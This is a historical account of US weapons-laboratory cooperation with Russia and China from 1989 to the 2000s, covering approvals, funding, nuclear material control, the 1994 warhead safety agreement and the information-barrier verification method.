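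Pavlovskii's published results had so impressed the US Air Force that in the early 1980s it asked Los Alamos to build a copy of one of his generators, at a cost of almost $300,000. He later asked the Americans why they hadn't just ordered one from him. Fowler took the 1989 letter home but didn't think the offer was serious, and he recalled that in any case "there was no way to respond".

In August 1990 Evgenii Avrorin, the chief scientist of Chelyabinsk-70, invited John Shaner of Los Alamos and three Livermore scientists to stop there on their way to a conference in Siberia. Everyone involved, including Avrorin, knew that two weeks or so wasn't enough time to get every approval, but Washington gave permission with less than a week to spare. The visitors came home with a list of 13 possible topics for joint work. That October, Viktor Mikhailov, who had led the Soviet team in 1988, invited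 an American delegation to Arzamas-16. He had met with Gorbachev's deputy twice to arrange it, and he promised that the Soviet side would not ask for a visit in return. Washington approved this visit too, but took longer to do so.

So officials could approve a single visit quickly when the hosts had set a date. They had much more trouble with a general plan.

### The plan of December 1990

After the two visits, the NSC told Energy Secretary James Watkins to produce a plan for any future ones, and Watkins passed the demand on to the laboratory directors. Shaner drafted a plan for Hecker, dated 10 December 1990. It called for an exchange of visits by the directors, then a meeting to settle topics and procedures, then technical talks on the details, and only then any joint work. Hecker sent the plan to the NSC. According to Shaner, the NSC was preoccupied with the Gulf War, and the laboratories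 heard nothing from Washington for about nine months.

The war explains only part of this silence, because the fighting ended on 28 February 1991 and the nine months after the plan ran until September. The plan also committed the government to very little, since officials could have approved the directors' visits and still ruled out any topic they disliked at the next stage.

Hecker later blamed the Energy Department. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Siegfried Hecker's Interview*, recorded in 2001, he said the department was too cautious to let him go, and that officials feared the scientists would get ahead of the diplomats and Congress would object. He also said he hadn't taken the matter to the NSC, which is hard to reconcile with Shaner's account. Hecker may have been thinking of the autumn of 1991, which he had just been discussing, or he may have forgotten a document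 he had sent ten years earlier. Both accounts could be true of different months, in which case the NSC left the plan unanswered and nobody at the Energy Department pressed for a reply.

Meanwhile, the Soviets pressed their offers harder. At a conference in San Diego in June 1991, Soviet physicists said that Gorbachev would raise the matter with President Bush at their July summit if the Americans showed interest, but that didn't happen. In September, a few weeks after the failed coup in Moscow, two Arzamas-16 physicists, Vladimir Chernyshev and Vladislav Mokhov, brought a proposal for joint fusion research to the apartment where Irvin Lindemuth of Los Alamos was staying. Their director, Vladimir Belugin, had already signed it, and it had a blank for Hecker's signature. Lindemuth told them he didn't know if his government was ready for this.

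Even if the NSC had answered promptly, the work might not have happened nine months earlier. Chernyshev and Mokhov apologised to Lindemuth that September for being unable to take him to Arzamas-16, and Lindemuth doubted that the Soviet side was quite ready. Joe Pilat, another member of the round table, warned his colleagues against assuming that the Gorbachev years were as open as the period that followed, because Soviet scientists still worked within a limited government agenda or at its edges.

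The suspicion in Washington also had some basis. Hecker acknowledged that the Americans had thought the Soviet scientists were interested only in intelligence. In 2001 he recalled arguing to the Energy Department in 1990 that American scientists could learn an enormous amount about the Soviet weapons programme by going there. A cautious official could easily have imagined someone at Arzamas-16 arguing that Soviet scientists could learn as much about the American programme by visiting the United States.

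### The retreat at Leesburg

By the autumn of 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up, and American officials had begun to worry that its weapons designers might go to work for Iraq or Iran. In November Congress passed the Nunn-Lugar legislation, named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, which set aside $400 million of the Pentagon's existing budget to help the Soviet Union destroy, move and guard its weapons. On 12 November William Dunlop, who ran treaty verification work at Livermore, proposed scientific cooperation to keep the designers at home, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Early Lab-to-Lab in Five Documents*. He sent his paper to Victor Alessi, the Energy Department's head of arms control, whom Hecker had been trying to persuade for more than a year.

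The decision came on 16 December 1991, at Watkins's retreat for the laboratory directors in Leesburg, Virginia. Bush had raised the danger of a "brain drain" at a recent cabinet meeting, and Watkins asked the directors what could keep the Soviet scientists in their jobs. Hecker said the Soviet institute directors must have ideas and suggested asking them. "Why don't you?" Watkins replied. At the end of the session, his chief of staff asked Hecker and John Nuckolls, the director of Livermore, whether they could get to Russia before Christmas.

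Hecker thus got in one evening what he had sought for well over a year. The secrets at risk were the same as before, but the president now wanted something the laboratories could supply, and once Watkins said it was important, Hecker recalled, "everyone felt liberated". Hecker himself shared little of the worry that had prompted the change. He told the round table that the danger of losing scientists to Iraq or Iran had always seemed small to him because they were patriots, and in an interview with Phippen (2020), in *Doomed to Cooperate*, he said that the brain drain never happened.

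The Russian side moved just as fast. Mikhailov later told Hecker that he had gone directly to President Yeltsin, who told him to go ahead. In January 1992 Lindemuth and a colleague travelled to Arzamas-16 and obtained dates for the American directors' visit. The Russian directors reached Livermore on 10 February and Los Alamos on 12 February, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*. Hecker recalled in *A visit to Russia's secret nuclear labs* that he landed in Sarov on 23 February.

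### The list of February 1992

On 29 February, the directors and their staff met at Chelyabinsk-70 to list things they could do together. The list started with scientific experiments, followed by nuclear material control, nuclear safety and security, and subjects related to arms control. The Russians wanted the list signed. The Americans signed after adding caveats that the agreement wasn't binding without the US government's approval.

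Hecker and Nuckolls stopped in Washington on the way home and briefed Watkins on 2 March. Watkins approved the scientific work almost immediately. He told them he couldn't approve the rest, including material control and even environmental work, because it had to go through the interagency process that governed all Nunn-Lugar programmes. As Shaner remembered it, the NSC held that the laboratories could do nothing on weapon safety and security without interagency oversight. Hecker told Phippen that Washington's main response to the list had been "No way are we going to do all those things."

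Talmadge's *Striking a Balance* (2005), which draws on interviews with American and Russian participants, reports that Watkins wanted to keep the laboratories out of nuclear security because the two governments were already starting talks on it. This was sensible, since if two American teams had made different offers about the same plutonium, the Russians could have played one against the other or waited to see which was in charge. Shaner conceded that the laboratories had "gotten a little carried away" over weapon safety. Hecker even thought that the Nunn-Lugar programme had protected the laboratories from accusations of making policy.

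The split was weak because it sorted the work by sensitivity without regard to urgency. Explosive physics could begin at once, while locks and inventories for plutonium had to wait. Officials were used to asking what a joint project might reveal to Moscow, but few asked what might happen to Russian plutonium without it. Bunn (2016), reviewing *Doomed to Cooperate*, a book Hecker edited, quotes Hecker's complaint that very few people in the government believed a weak Russia was a greater threat than a strong one.

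The environmental work began after only a short delay. In October 1992, fourteen Americans flew to Chelyabinsk-70 for a week-long conference that produced twelve proposals. Work on weapon safety could not begin until the two governments reached an agreement in December 1994.

### Ground rules and struck items

Alessi and Robert Gallucci of the State Department drew up ground rules for the work they would allow, but the sources disagree about when. Shaner described settling the rules with the two officials in May 1992, the Center for Nonproliferation Studies files the document under April, and *National laboratory technical exchanges with institutions and laboratories*, an article in a nuclear materials journal, says that the departments established guidelines in March. These may all be stages of the same process.

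Under the rules, the laboratories had to brief Washington on everything they did and support the State Department's programmes in Russia. The joint projects had to be unrelated to weapons and were meant to give weapons scientists a reason to stay where they were. Hecker thought the rules were sensible and left the laboratories enough freedom. Through the rules, the laboratories also gained interagency approval for a whole class of work at once. This may be the most useful thing reviewers did in these years, because the scientists then knew in advance what they could do.

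The reviewers had reason to worry. At a meeting in Moscow in late May, Pavlovskii handed Steve Younger, who managed the pulsed-power work at Los Alamos, an 11-page list of proposed topics and asked for his comments by morning. Younger crossed out huge sections. Some items were very sensitive, he recalled, and others were "outright classified". The Russians told him they wanted to work with the other nuclear superpower on nuclear topics, including peaceful uses of nuclear explosives. A laboratory eager to please a new partner could have approved one of those topics, and scientists who understand the physics can reveal a lot in a friendly conversation.

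Still, a Los Alamos scientist struck the items out overnight by applying classification rules he already knew. The episode is a good argument for clear rules and for sending people who understand them.

When Younger, Fowler, Lindemuth and a colleague arrived at Arzamas-16 in June, Belugin told them that Americans "talk, talk, talk but never do anything". He said this would be their last visit unless it produced something substantive, and walked out. By Friday the two sides had picked six topics in pulsed power and signed a protocol promising experiments on two of them within the next fiscal year.

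### Paying for the first experiments

The Energy Department backed the experiments but did not fund them. Hecker paid for them from laboratory-directed research and development funds, the part of a laboratory's budget that its director can spend on research of his choice. He said the laboratory was "on extremely thin ice". Some people in Washington thought the scientists might be helping the Russians with weapons or giving away secrets, and others thought the money would end up with the Communist Party. Younger and Shaner made many trips there to explain their work.

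The payment terms were designed to be hard to criticize. Los Alamos would pay Arzamas-16 only when it delivered the work, so nobody could complain that the Russians had taken money in advance and spent it on something else. After paying, Los Alamos didn't track in detail how Arzamas-16 used the money.

Pavlovskii and Chernyshev came to Los Alamos in October 1992 to sign the first contracts. Los Alamos agreed to pay $100,000 for a test of Chernyshev's large high-current generator at Arzamas-16. It would pay another $100,000 for five of Pavlovskii's generators, which the two teams would use in a series of experiments at Los Alamos, and would cover the Russians' travel. The five generators cost a third of what the laboratory had spent a decade earlier on copying one.

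Payment on delivery protected the Americans but hurt the institute, which couldn't pay regular salaries. In August 1993, ten months after the contracts, Belugin told Younger privately, with no security staff present, that the Americans had made many promises but sent no money. If America wasn't going to help, he said, "we are going to have to do something else". Younger reported the conversation to Senator Pete Domenici, who summed it up on the Senate floor as driving the Russians into the hands of the Chinese. Congress then gave $35 million to a new programme that paired American companies with institutes in the former Soviet Union. The laboratories received the money only at the end of fiscal year 1994, after what one of them called "great bureaucratic arm wrestling".

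Pavlovskii died in February 1993, before the first joint experiment. It was planned for August, but the Russians weren't ready and postponed it by a month. In September they successfully tested Chernyshev's ten-foot-tall generator with American instruments attached. In October eight Russians came to Los Alamos and helped measure the critical field of a high-temperature superconductor, the strongest magnetic field it can withstand before it stops superconducting. These measurements were the first joint Russian-American experiments inside the laboratory's fence.

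More than four years passed between his letter and the first experiment. Security review can account for much of the time up to March 1992. Choosing topics, writing contracts of a new kind and preparing a generator took the next eighteen months.

Other laboratories copied the model. *National laboratory technical exchanges with institutions and laboratories* reports more than 200 contracts with over 40 institutes in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus since October 1992. The contracts totaled a little over $5 million, an average of roughly $25,000.

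### The International Science and Technology Center

Secretary of State James Baker proposed an International Science and Technology Center, through which the United States, the European Union and Japan would pay unemployed weapons scientists to do civilian research. Hecker promoted it at Arzamas-16 in February 1992, but Belugin and the weapons designer Yuri Trutnev thought it nearly worthless. They told Hecker that as the work approached sensitive subjects such as nonproliferation, they would share things with Los Alamos that they wouldn't share with a wider international group.

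The centre was formally launched in May 1992, according to the chronology in Los Alamos Science, but did not pay out substantial sums until 1994. The laboratories had signed contracts within five months of the launch, but their money arrived only a few months before the centre's. Arzamas-16 received its first American money for the experiments of autumn 1993.

The centre also had far more to spend. By 1996 its funding came to about $84 million, and Shaner thought the two Russian weapons institutes had received a quarter to a third of it. Los Alamos expected to send about $550,000 to Russia that year for joint science. The two channels worked well together. Scientists identified worthwhile projects, and the centre had government money to carry them out on a larger scale. It eventually paid for seven or eight of the twelve environmental proposals that came out of the October 1992 conference.

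### Material control between governments

Nuclear material control means guarding, measuring and keeping accounts of plutonium and enriched uranium so that nobody can steal or lose them. The Soviet system had relied on guards, closed borders and fear. One of the chief designers at Arzamas-16 told Shaner that Americans were lucky because their borders had always leaked, which had forced them to build controls into their plants. The Russians kept many paper records, but nobody checked them against what was in the vaults. A plant manager with more plutonium than his quota required would set some aside for a bad month and sometimes lose track of it. By 1993 Ron Augustson, who worked on the subject for Los Alamos, had concluded that the Russians didn't have a good idea of how much material they had at any given place.

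The government talks on this problem began in early 1992 with about $10 million, or 2.5 percent of the first Nunn-Lugar money, according to Talmadge. The Defense Department paid for the programme, the Energy Department managed most of it and the State Department cleared the travel, so all three had to agree before anyone could say anything to the Russians. A senior US official she quotes estimated that this allowed one significant exchange every few months.

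The Russians repeatedly refused to include any material that could go into a bomb. In September 1993 the two governments agreed on a model security upgrade at Elektrostal, a civilian fuel plant, but only for a production line that handled low-enriched uranium. The plant also held thousands of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which the agreement did nothing to protect. By December 1993 work had also stopped on a large storehouse for material from dismantled warheads. The Pentagon wanted to spend all the money in the United States, and the Russians wouldn't accept that their own staff might be a threat.

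Plutonium control was the weak part of the Nunn-Lugar programme, which did a lot of good elsewhere. By 1996 the programme had spent more than $1 billion, mostly on destroying missiles and filling in their silos, and had helped to move warheads from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan back to Russia. Formal negotiation suits such work because a treaty can specify how many missiles must be destroyed, and the silos are easy to count. But to agree on better control of plutonium, Russian officials had to admit to a foreign government that they had a problem, which Paul White of Los Alamos thought they "weren't about to admit officially".

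### Curtis's approval

In early 1993 Hecker wrote to the new Energy Secretary, Hazel O'Leary, that controlling nuclear materials in the former Soviet Union was the most important national security issue facing her department. He got little response for more than a year. In January 1994 he and Belugin signed an umbrella contract, capped at $2 million, that let the two laboratories start new scientific projects without renegotiating the legal terms each time. Augustson and his colleague Mark Mullen had asked to include material control. Hecker told them he couldn't without the Energy Department's approval, so the two sides wrote a plan and kept it ready.

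Charles Curtis, the new under secretary in charge of national security programmes, gave the approval. Hecker happened to meet him for the first time the day after a congressional hearing on reported thefts of Russian nuclear material, where members had criticised Curtis for the lack of progress. Thomas Cochran of NRDC, who had run the seismic stations in Kazakhstan, had helped bring about the hearing. Curtis asked Hecker what he wanted to do. Hecker asked for $2 million for that fiscal year and perhaps $10 million for the next, and Curtis said he would find the money. The magazine's chronology dates the meeting to March 1994, but Hecker remembered it as April, which fits better with the contracts being signed about six weeks later, in June.

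Younger telephoned Radi Il'kaev, a senior scientist at Arzamas-16, who got permission from Moscow within a weekend. In June Hecker signed the first six contracts, and within two months the two laboratories were building a demonstration system at Arzamas-16, with half the equipment from each country. The system, which was running by January 1995, used central computers to monitor the material and set off an alarm when anyone made an unauthorised change.

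On the same trip in June, Hecker's team visited the Kurchatov Institute, a civilian centre just off the street in Moscow. They found a reactor with a large stock of highly enriched uranium, a guard without a rifle, and some windows without bars. Kurchatov joined the programme and later introduced the Americans to the Russian navy, which stored reactor fuel for its ships and submarines.

By 1996 the programme had spread from one Russian institute to eight. Its budget had grown from $2 million to $45 million, according to the magazine's chronology, though the larger figure may also include government-run programmes. The Energy Department also took over the Pentagon's part of the work, on the understanding that it would follow the laboratories' practice of paying Russians for their labour and buying Russian equipment.

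The early pace didn't last. After 13 years and more than $1 billion, Talmadge found, the two countries had adequately secured less than half of the vulnerable material. She blames officials in Washington and Moscow for taking more and more control over the programme from the late 1990s. She argues that some of the first sites were among the most sensitive in Russia, and that equally delicate work on naval fuel continued to go well in the same years, so the slowdown can't be explained by scientists having done the easy sites first. In her view, officials should set the aims and provide the money and legal framework, and scientists should negotiate the individual projects. The ground rules of 1992 had come close to that arrangement, but only for basic science.

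### How much of the delay came from review

Watkins decided to keep the laboratories out of material control, and about 25 months passed before Curtis decided to let them work on it. Officials spent very little of that time considering a proposal. The laboratories first had a concrete plan in January 1994, and Curtis approved it about three months later, at his first meeting with Hecker.

That figure makes the review look faster than it was. Talmadge notes that the laboratories had wanted to do this work since early 1992. They made no proposal because Watkins had told them that the subject was a matter for the governments. Hecker's letter to O'Leary suggests that an earlier proposal might have gone unanswered.

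The Russians might not have agreed any sooner to cooperate on nuclear material control, although they did put it on the joint list in February 1992. On the same visit, Hecker asked how they would check within a couple of hours that all their plutonium was there, and got "stony silence". Trutnev began to talk a little more openly in April 1993. Belugin did not admit to Hecker that they had a problem until June 1994, after Hecker had asked him three times how he knew that nobody was taking plutonium out of the city in a lunchbox. Pilat thought that the Russian bureaucracy was at least as responsible as the American one for the stalemate between the governments.

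A parallel effort supports the same conclusion. Lundy, in *The Beginnings of the American Lab-to-Lab Export Control Interactions*, describes trying from 1993 to interest the Russian atomic energy ministry in controls on nuclear exports. The Energy Department had allowed him to raise the subject, but the ministry was not receptive until 1996, and he thought the Americans had been ready at least two years earlier. The comparison isn't exact, because the ministry badly needed export income and so had its own reason to avoid the subject.

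The laboratories also used some of the waiting time well. At a seminar in St Petersburg in October 1992, paid for by the Nunn-Lugar programme, Mullen drew a computerised accounting system on a paper napkin for Sergei Zykov of Arzamas-16, who understood it at once. Zykov and Il'kaev were among the Russians who had been working on the stalled storehouse. The 1994 plan came together in days because the two had been holding discussions with Mullen and Augustson for almost two years. Younger could settle the matter by telephone because he had spent 1993 running experiments with Il'kaev's institute.

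In the autumn of 1993, the specialists on both sides were working closely together and decided to ask for permission. The American restriction was probably their main obstacle from then until Curtis's approval roughly six months later. For the year and a half before that autumn, Russian reluctance would probably have stopped most of the work at the weapons institutes even without the restriction, but the restriction kept anyone from testing this.

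## Nuclear warhead safety: exchanges with Russia and China, 1994–2014

In 1994 the US government set up separate exchanges between its nuclear weapons laboratories and those of Russia and China. The exchange with Russia was based on a signed agreement and later on a presidential directive, and over ten years it covered the transport, monitoring and dismantling of warheads. The exchange with China had no such agreement or directive and dealt mainly with guarding nuclear material, export controls and monitoring the test ban. It ended in 1999, after a House committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

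### From a Russian offer to the agreement of 1994

In December 1992, Russian weapons scientists visiting Los Alamos asked for a separate meeting about taking warheads apart. They said the work was on schedule but some problems might slow it down. Radi Il'kaev of Arzamas-16 named several subjects he wanted to consult the Americans about. Paul White of Los Alamos agreed to involve the two governments, as he recalled in *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement*, a collection of interviews with people on both sides, but Washington didn't respond.

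Watkins's ruling of March 1992 let the laboratories do basic science but reserved sensitive subjects, including warhead safety, for the governments. Sandia, the third American weapons laboratory, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of the country's warheads, partly worked around this restriction. One of its vice presidents, Roger Hagengruber, set aside $1 million from its weapons budget for work with the Russians. Early in 1993 Sandia started the Surety Technology Initiative ("surety" is the laboratories' word for safety and security together), and Los Alamos and Livermore joined.

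The three laboratories chose subjects close to warhead safety that they could discuss without revealing secrets, such as risk assessment, secure transport, the handling of explosives and accident-resistant containers. The State Department approved joint seminars. David Nokes, who led the initiative, recalled that nobody in Washington was willing to say no and a few people were willing to say yes. By the end of September 1993, the laboratories had 40 projects under way, together worth $500,000, and had met several hundred Russian specialists.

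Washington's silence had stopped Hecker's 1990 plan, but it did little harm this time because the laboratories had their own money and permission to hold seminars. They could start without an answer to the larger question.

The Clinton administration, which had been reviewing its nuclear policies since January 1993, authorised preliminary talks for that October, and the Russians brought a draft. Formal negotiations began in February 1994 and took only two more short rounds. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary and Viktor Mikhailov, by then Russia's minister of atomic energy, signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement on 16 December 1994, two years after Il'kaev's offer. It came into force the following June.

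### Terms of the agreement

The U.S. and Russian governments' *Exchange of Technical Information in the Field of Nuclear Warhead Safety* (1994) permitted work on three subjects. The two countries could exchange information on keeping warheads and their materials safe during dismantlement. They could work on protecting warheads "through external means", which in practice meant containers, vehicles, sensors and emergency equipment. They could also assess what the open literature revealed about warhead design and recommend criteria for what should be published.

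Each government wanted something from the other on that last subject, because a recipe that leaks in one country is available to terrorists in the other.

The agreement limited the exchange to unclassified information. Either side could still mark information it provided as sensitive, and the recipient then had to share it only with people who needed it and keep it from third countries. Each side paid its own costs unless they agreed otherwise in writing. The agreement ran for five years, and either government could end it with six months' notice.

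A steering committee of officials from the US and Russian energy and defence ministries approved the programme of work by consensus. Each of the four ministries therefore had a veto, but all four handled warheads and could judge the technical risk. The State Department and the National Security Council had no seat on the committee. The detailed plan for any joint experiment also needed approval from the US Energy Department and its Russian counterpart.

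### Presidential Decision Directive 47

President Clinton widened the cooperation in 1996. He wanted Russia to accept a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty with no exception for small explosions, and in August 1995 he wrote to Yeltsin that the United States was also interested in more joint work by the laboratories. American and Russian experts met in London in December. Freedman, then at the Pentagon, asked Lev Ryabev, Mikhailov's deputy, what worried him most about maintaining Russia's weapons without tests, and Ryabev answered, "People." Small changes to a warhead add up over the years, and scientists who had never designed or tested one might not recognise a dangerous change.

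An NSC staff member, Steven Andreasen, sent the draft directive up on 12 February 1996, after all the relevant departments had cleared it. Clinton signed it on 21 March, less than six weeks later. The White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-47* (1996), which remained secret for years, approved three areas of cooperation:

- computing, experiments and materials, including the basic physics of plasmas, high explosives and strong magnetic fields
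- the safety and security of warheads, including the exchange of data on past accidents and near-accidents
- methods of monitoring a test ban, including ways to detect a muffled explosion

The Energy Secretary ran the programme and had to confirm, consulting the Defense and State secretaries where appropriate, that each item would not endanger the security of American weapons, improve the military performance of Russian ones, or increase the risk of proliferation. The work had to stay unclassified. Anything with a direct application to weapons design or outside the approved areas needed a new decision by the president. Until he decided, American scientists could discuss a new subject only enough to understand what the Russians wanted.

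Like the 1992 ground rules, the procedure approved a whole class of work in advance. The Energy and Defense secretaries had to brief the Deputies Committee at least once a year, and again before any significant expansion or cut. If a department objected on security or foreign-policy grounds, the question went to the president, and the change could not proceed in the meantime. This rule could delay a laboratory's plans to expand the programme, but it also kept a hostile department from cutting the programme on its own.

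Two passages would have given the Russians some reason for caution if they had been able to read them. One stated purpose was to learn more about Russia's nuclear weapons programme. Cooperation could also "only take place in the overall context of positive United States-Russian relations", so even the safety work depended on how the two governments were getting along.

### Vetting the projects

Victor Reis of the Energy Department and Ryabev turned the directive into a joint protocol, signed in Moscow on 24 June 1996. Although the three areas had been approved, the details of each project were still open to dispute. Freedman, who became the Energy Department's main contact for the programme, recalled that it was difficult to describe topics "so as to pass inspection by wary officials from both sides". An American office collected all the Russian proposals and American replies. In Russia,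 the atomic energy ministry wrote the detailed instructions under the foreign ministry's general direction. Ryabev remembered having little trouble getting approval, but Vladimir Rogachev of Arzamas-16 said in the *Roundtable Discussion* that some Russian agencies had balked.

The worst dispute was over computers. Mikhailov had left a meeting with O'Leary believing that the United States would supply modern high-speed machines. The State and Commerce departments prohibited the transfer, and Reis couldn't persuade them to allow it. The directive specifically allowed Russian and American scientists to discuss mathematical methods for highly parallel computers, but the Russians couldn't buy the computers to run them on.

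The refusal had a sound security argument behind it. Once a country stops testing, it depends on simulation to judge its warheads, so a faster computer might well improve Russian weapons. But export controls did not stop every shipment. In 1998 IBM's Russian subsidiary pleaded guilty to exporting computers to Arzamas-16 without the required licence. The refusal also caused diplomatic friction, because an energy secretary had appeared to promise something that two other departments could forbid, and Freedman called it a sore point for years.

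Even an approved exchange moved slowly when it concerned the most delicate subject. Scientists held the first formal workshop on the safety of dismantling warheads in June 2000 at Sarov, formerly Arzamas-16, seven and a half years after Il'kaev had raised the problem. Livermore scientists described a solvent, dimethyl sulfoxide, that dissolves high explosive stuck to other warhead parts. The Russians said the United States had "given us a gift". John Ruminer, who led the American delegation, came home confident that Russian safety procedures were as strict as American ones.

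### TOBOS

Several participants rated a project on monitoring warheads in storage and transit among the most successful. Custodians need to know that a warhead is still in its container and in good condition, preferably without sending people to open the container. Sandia had developed a monitoring system called T-1, and its Moscow counterpart, the Research Institute of Automation, had developed the Automated Monitoring and Inventory System (AMIS). The two laboratories exchanged equipment and tested each other's systems. Both worked and turned out to do much the same job.

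In the next project, TOBOS (a Russian abbreviation for technologies for the safety of hazardous systems), they tested AMIS outside the laboratory, with versions for a storage building, a road vehicle and a train, at defence ministry sites in the north of St Petersburg. Andrey Sviridov, who worked on TOBOS for the Moscow institute, believed it was the only project under the agreement to involve both countries' weapons laboratories and military agencies. The Russian partner was the 12th Main Directorate, which looks after the country's nuclear warheads. After TOBOS ended, the defence ministry began using some of the tested technology at its own facilities.

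TOBOS is better evidence of the exchange's value than the number of workshops held. The Russians guarding warheads used the results, and the Americans benefited from safer Russian warheads without learning how they were built. The sensors monitored the container and its surroundings, so Sandia's scientists didn't need to look inside.

### The information barrier of 2000

Dismantlement raised a harder problem. If one country says that a sealed container holds plutonium from a warhead, the other will want to check. But a detailed radiation measurement can reveal the amount and composition of the plutonium, and therefore something about the warhead's design.

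The two sides had solved a small version of this problem in 1988, during the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet experts worried that the Americans' measuring cables would pick up secrets from the bomb's electromagnetic pulse, and they had trouble explaining the worry without revealing the secrets. Evgenii Avrorin of Chelyabinsk-70 recalled that the teams filtered out the high-frequency part of the signal, which nobody needed for measuring the yield.

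An information barrier reveals only the answer to an agreed question. In August 2000, American scientists demonstrated one to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos, using a real weapon component in a closed container. The detectors sent data to a computer inside a shielded enclosure, and coloured lights showed the visitors the answer.

Suppose the agreed question is "Does this container hold at least 500 grams of weapon-grade plutonium?" The following numbers are invented, but the method is the usual one.

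1. A gamma-ray detector compares two forms of plutonium in the container and finds 0.06 grams of plutonium-240 for every gram of plutonium-239. The agreed limit for weapon-grade material is 0.10, so the plutonium passes.
2. Plutonium-240 gives off neutrons in small bursts as its atoms split on their own. A neutron counter uses the bursts to work out that the container holds 60 grams of it.
3. The computer divides 60 by 0.06 and gets 1,000 grams of plutonium-239. Adding the two gives 1,060 grams, if it ignores the small amounts of other isotopes.
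4. Since 1,060 is more than 500, a green light comes on. The computer doesn't display or keep the other numbers.

The inspector learns that the answer is yes. A container with 4,000 grams would have produced the same light.

Both governments have to fix the threshold in advance. An inspector who could choose a new one each time might ask about 4 kilograms, then 2 or 6, and keep halving the range. Six questions would reveal any mass between zero and 8 kilograms to within 125 grams, which the barrier is meant to prevent.

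The other difficulty is trusting the equipment. A host that builds it might make the green light come on for an empty box, and an inspector that builds it might make it secretly store the readings. The Los Alamos equipment could also run in an open mode on unclassified samples, with its data visible, so that visitors could compare the result with contents they already knew. This helps catch faults and crude cheating but can't rule out a hidden instruction that operates only when a real weapon component is inside, so both sides also need to examine the hardware and software.

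The demonstration grew out of efforts to monitor a Russian storehouse for material from dismantled warheads, and similar work soon became part of the warhead exchange. When the two governments renewed the agreement in 2000, they added dismantlement to it in what White called a "deliberately ambiguous statement". Dozens of workshops and projects followed. White told the interviewers that the governments have never used the techniques in practice and that the techniques "remain on the shelf".

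### Why the Russian agreement lapsed

The attacks of 11 September 2001 led to more work, including over 36 projects on detecting and responding to nuclear terrorism, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons*. But by the autumn of 2002, Freedman saw that funding and the range of permitted topics were shrinking. In 2003, Russian politicians told scientists at Chelyabinsk-70 to stop signing contracts. The agreement expired in 2005, and the laboratories finished the last projects by 2009.

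Participants still disagree about the cause. Some Americans blamed tighter security in Russia. Others pointed to new American demands on legal liability, which took years to negotiate, and no one could sign contracts in the meantime. Several on both sides thought the programme had taken on too much. Olga Vorontsova of Arzamas-16 said its topics had strayed far from warhead safety, and Robert Huelskamp of Sandia complained that officials had added arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation.

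These subjects were hard to separate. Hafemeister, in *US nuclear security cooperation with Russia and transparency*, notes that a number of US-Russian negotiations on warheads and nuclear material combined arms control with non-proliferation. But an official who might approve a better container could reasonably object to a foreigner watching a warhead being dismantled. Rodion Voznyuk of Chelyabinsk-70 recalled that the authorities rejected proposals for computer models of dismantlement and for monitoring dismantled warheads. The ambiguous wording of 2000 had allowed negotiators to agree to those topics without settling what either government would accept.

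### The exchange with China

The American government itself asked for the exchange with China when, in July 1994, Robert Einhorn, a deputy assistant secretary of state, requested that the Energy Department set up scientific contacts to support American arms control policy. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle 1998) gives the fullest account of what followed. Nancy Prindle managed the programme's projects at Sandia, so she had reason to present it well, but she also recorded what the Chinese wouldn't do.

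Einhorn wanted to start with arms control and non-proliferation and consider other subjects case by case. The Chinese partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons. The China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian body, joined later. Each side paid its own costs, unlike in Russia, where the United States provided money.

An interagency group oversaw the American side. A State Department bureau chaired it, and its members included the Energy and Defense departments, the National Security Council, the White House science office and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The group gave policy guidance and reviewed the results, and the laboratories had to coordinate their foreign contacts with it. Some proposals also waited for the Energy Department. In 1998 Prindle listed three export-control projects as "pending" there.

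On paper, this oversight was broader than what the steering committee of the Russian agreement provided, but it protected the work less. Departments and laboratory directors had created the programme through letters, so no agreement required the American government to give notice before ending it.

Chinese security review mattered as much as American review. Until 1998 a military commission on defence science had the final say over the Chinese Academy's activities. As of June 1998, the commission had still not allowed the Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had run China's nuclear tests, to work with the Americans, although the institute's scientists had informally suggested a project.

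The main joint project was a model storage site at the Institute of Atomic Energy's safeguards laboratory, just outside Beijing. The two sides were to show how to guard, measure and account for real nuclear material in a vault-type room. The Chinese supplied the room, the material and the instruments that measure it without opening the containers. The Americans supplied intrusion sensors, a computer to control entry and alarms, and the accounting software. The demonstration took place in July 1998. The system resembled the one that Los Alamos and Arzamas-16 had built in 1994, but it showed what China could do at its real storage sites without revealing their contents to the Americans.

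A workshop on export controls in August 1997 may have had a more immediate use. Eighteen scientists traveled 28 hours from the Chinese Academy's base in Mianyang to Beijing, the same week China issued new rules on nuclear exports. One of the academy's representatives concluded that its scientists knew which technologies mattered and "the government has to listen to us". The US embassy valued the meeting as its "only inroad" into China's military nuclear work.

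### The seismic experiment that China declined

In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of the seismic waves from mining blasts in both countries, which could have helped stations that monitor the test ban tell such blasts from nuclear explosions. The Chinese Academy declined because it considered the work outside its field, and the Northwest Institute because it feared revealing information that outsiders could use to calculate the yields of China's past tests.

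Its fear made technical sense. Analysts could have used data from blasts of known size in China to correct their estimates from old recordings of Chinese tests, much as the NRDC project had used Nevada tests to correct estimates of Soviet ones.

The Americans had wanted such information for years. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited the Lop Nur test site as a private citizen in the early 1980s. According to Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Agnew told his hosts he was interested in geology and took home pieces of drilled rock for American scientists who wanted to know about the ground there. What American visitors learned about the geology and depth of Chinese test tunnels later allowed more precise estimates of Chinese yields, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026).

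Americans debating the exchange focused on what China might learn. The Northwest Institute's refusal shows that information moved in both directions, and that Chinese officials could run a security review for the same reasons as American officials.

### The request for permissive action links

China also asked for older versions of the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed without authorisation. The United States never supplied them. Prindle's list of current and proposed projects includes waste management, clean coal and tracking nuclear shipments, but not warhead locks.

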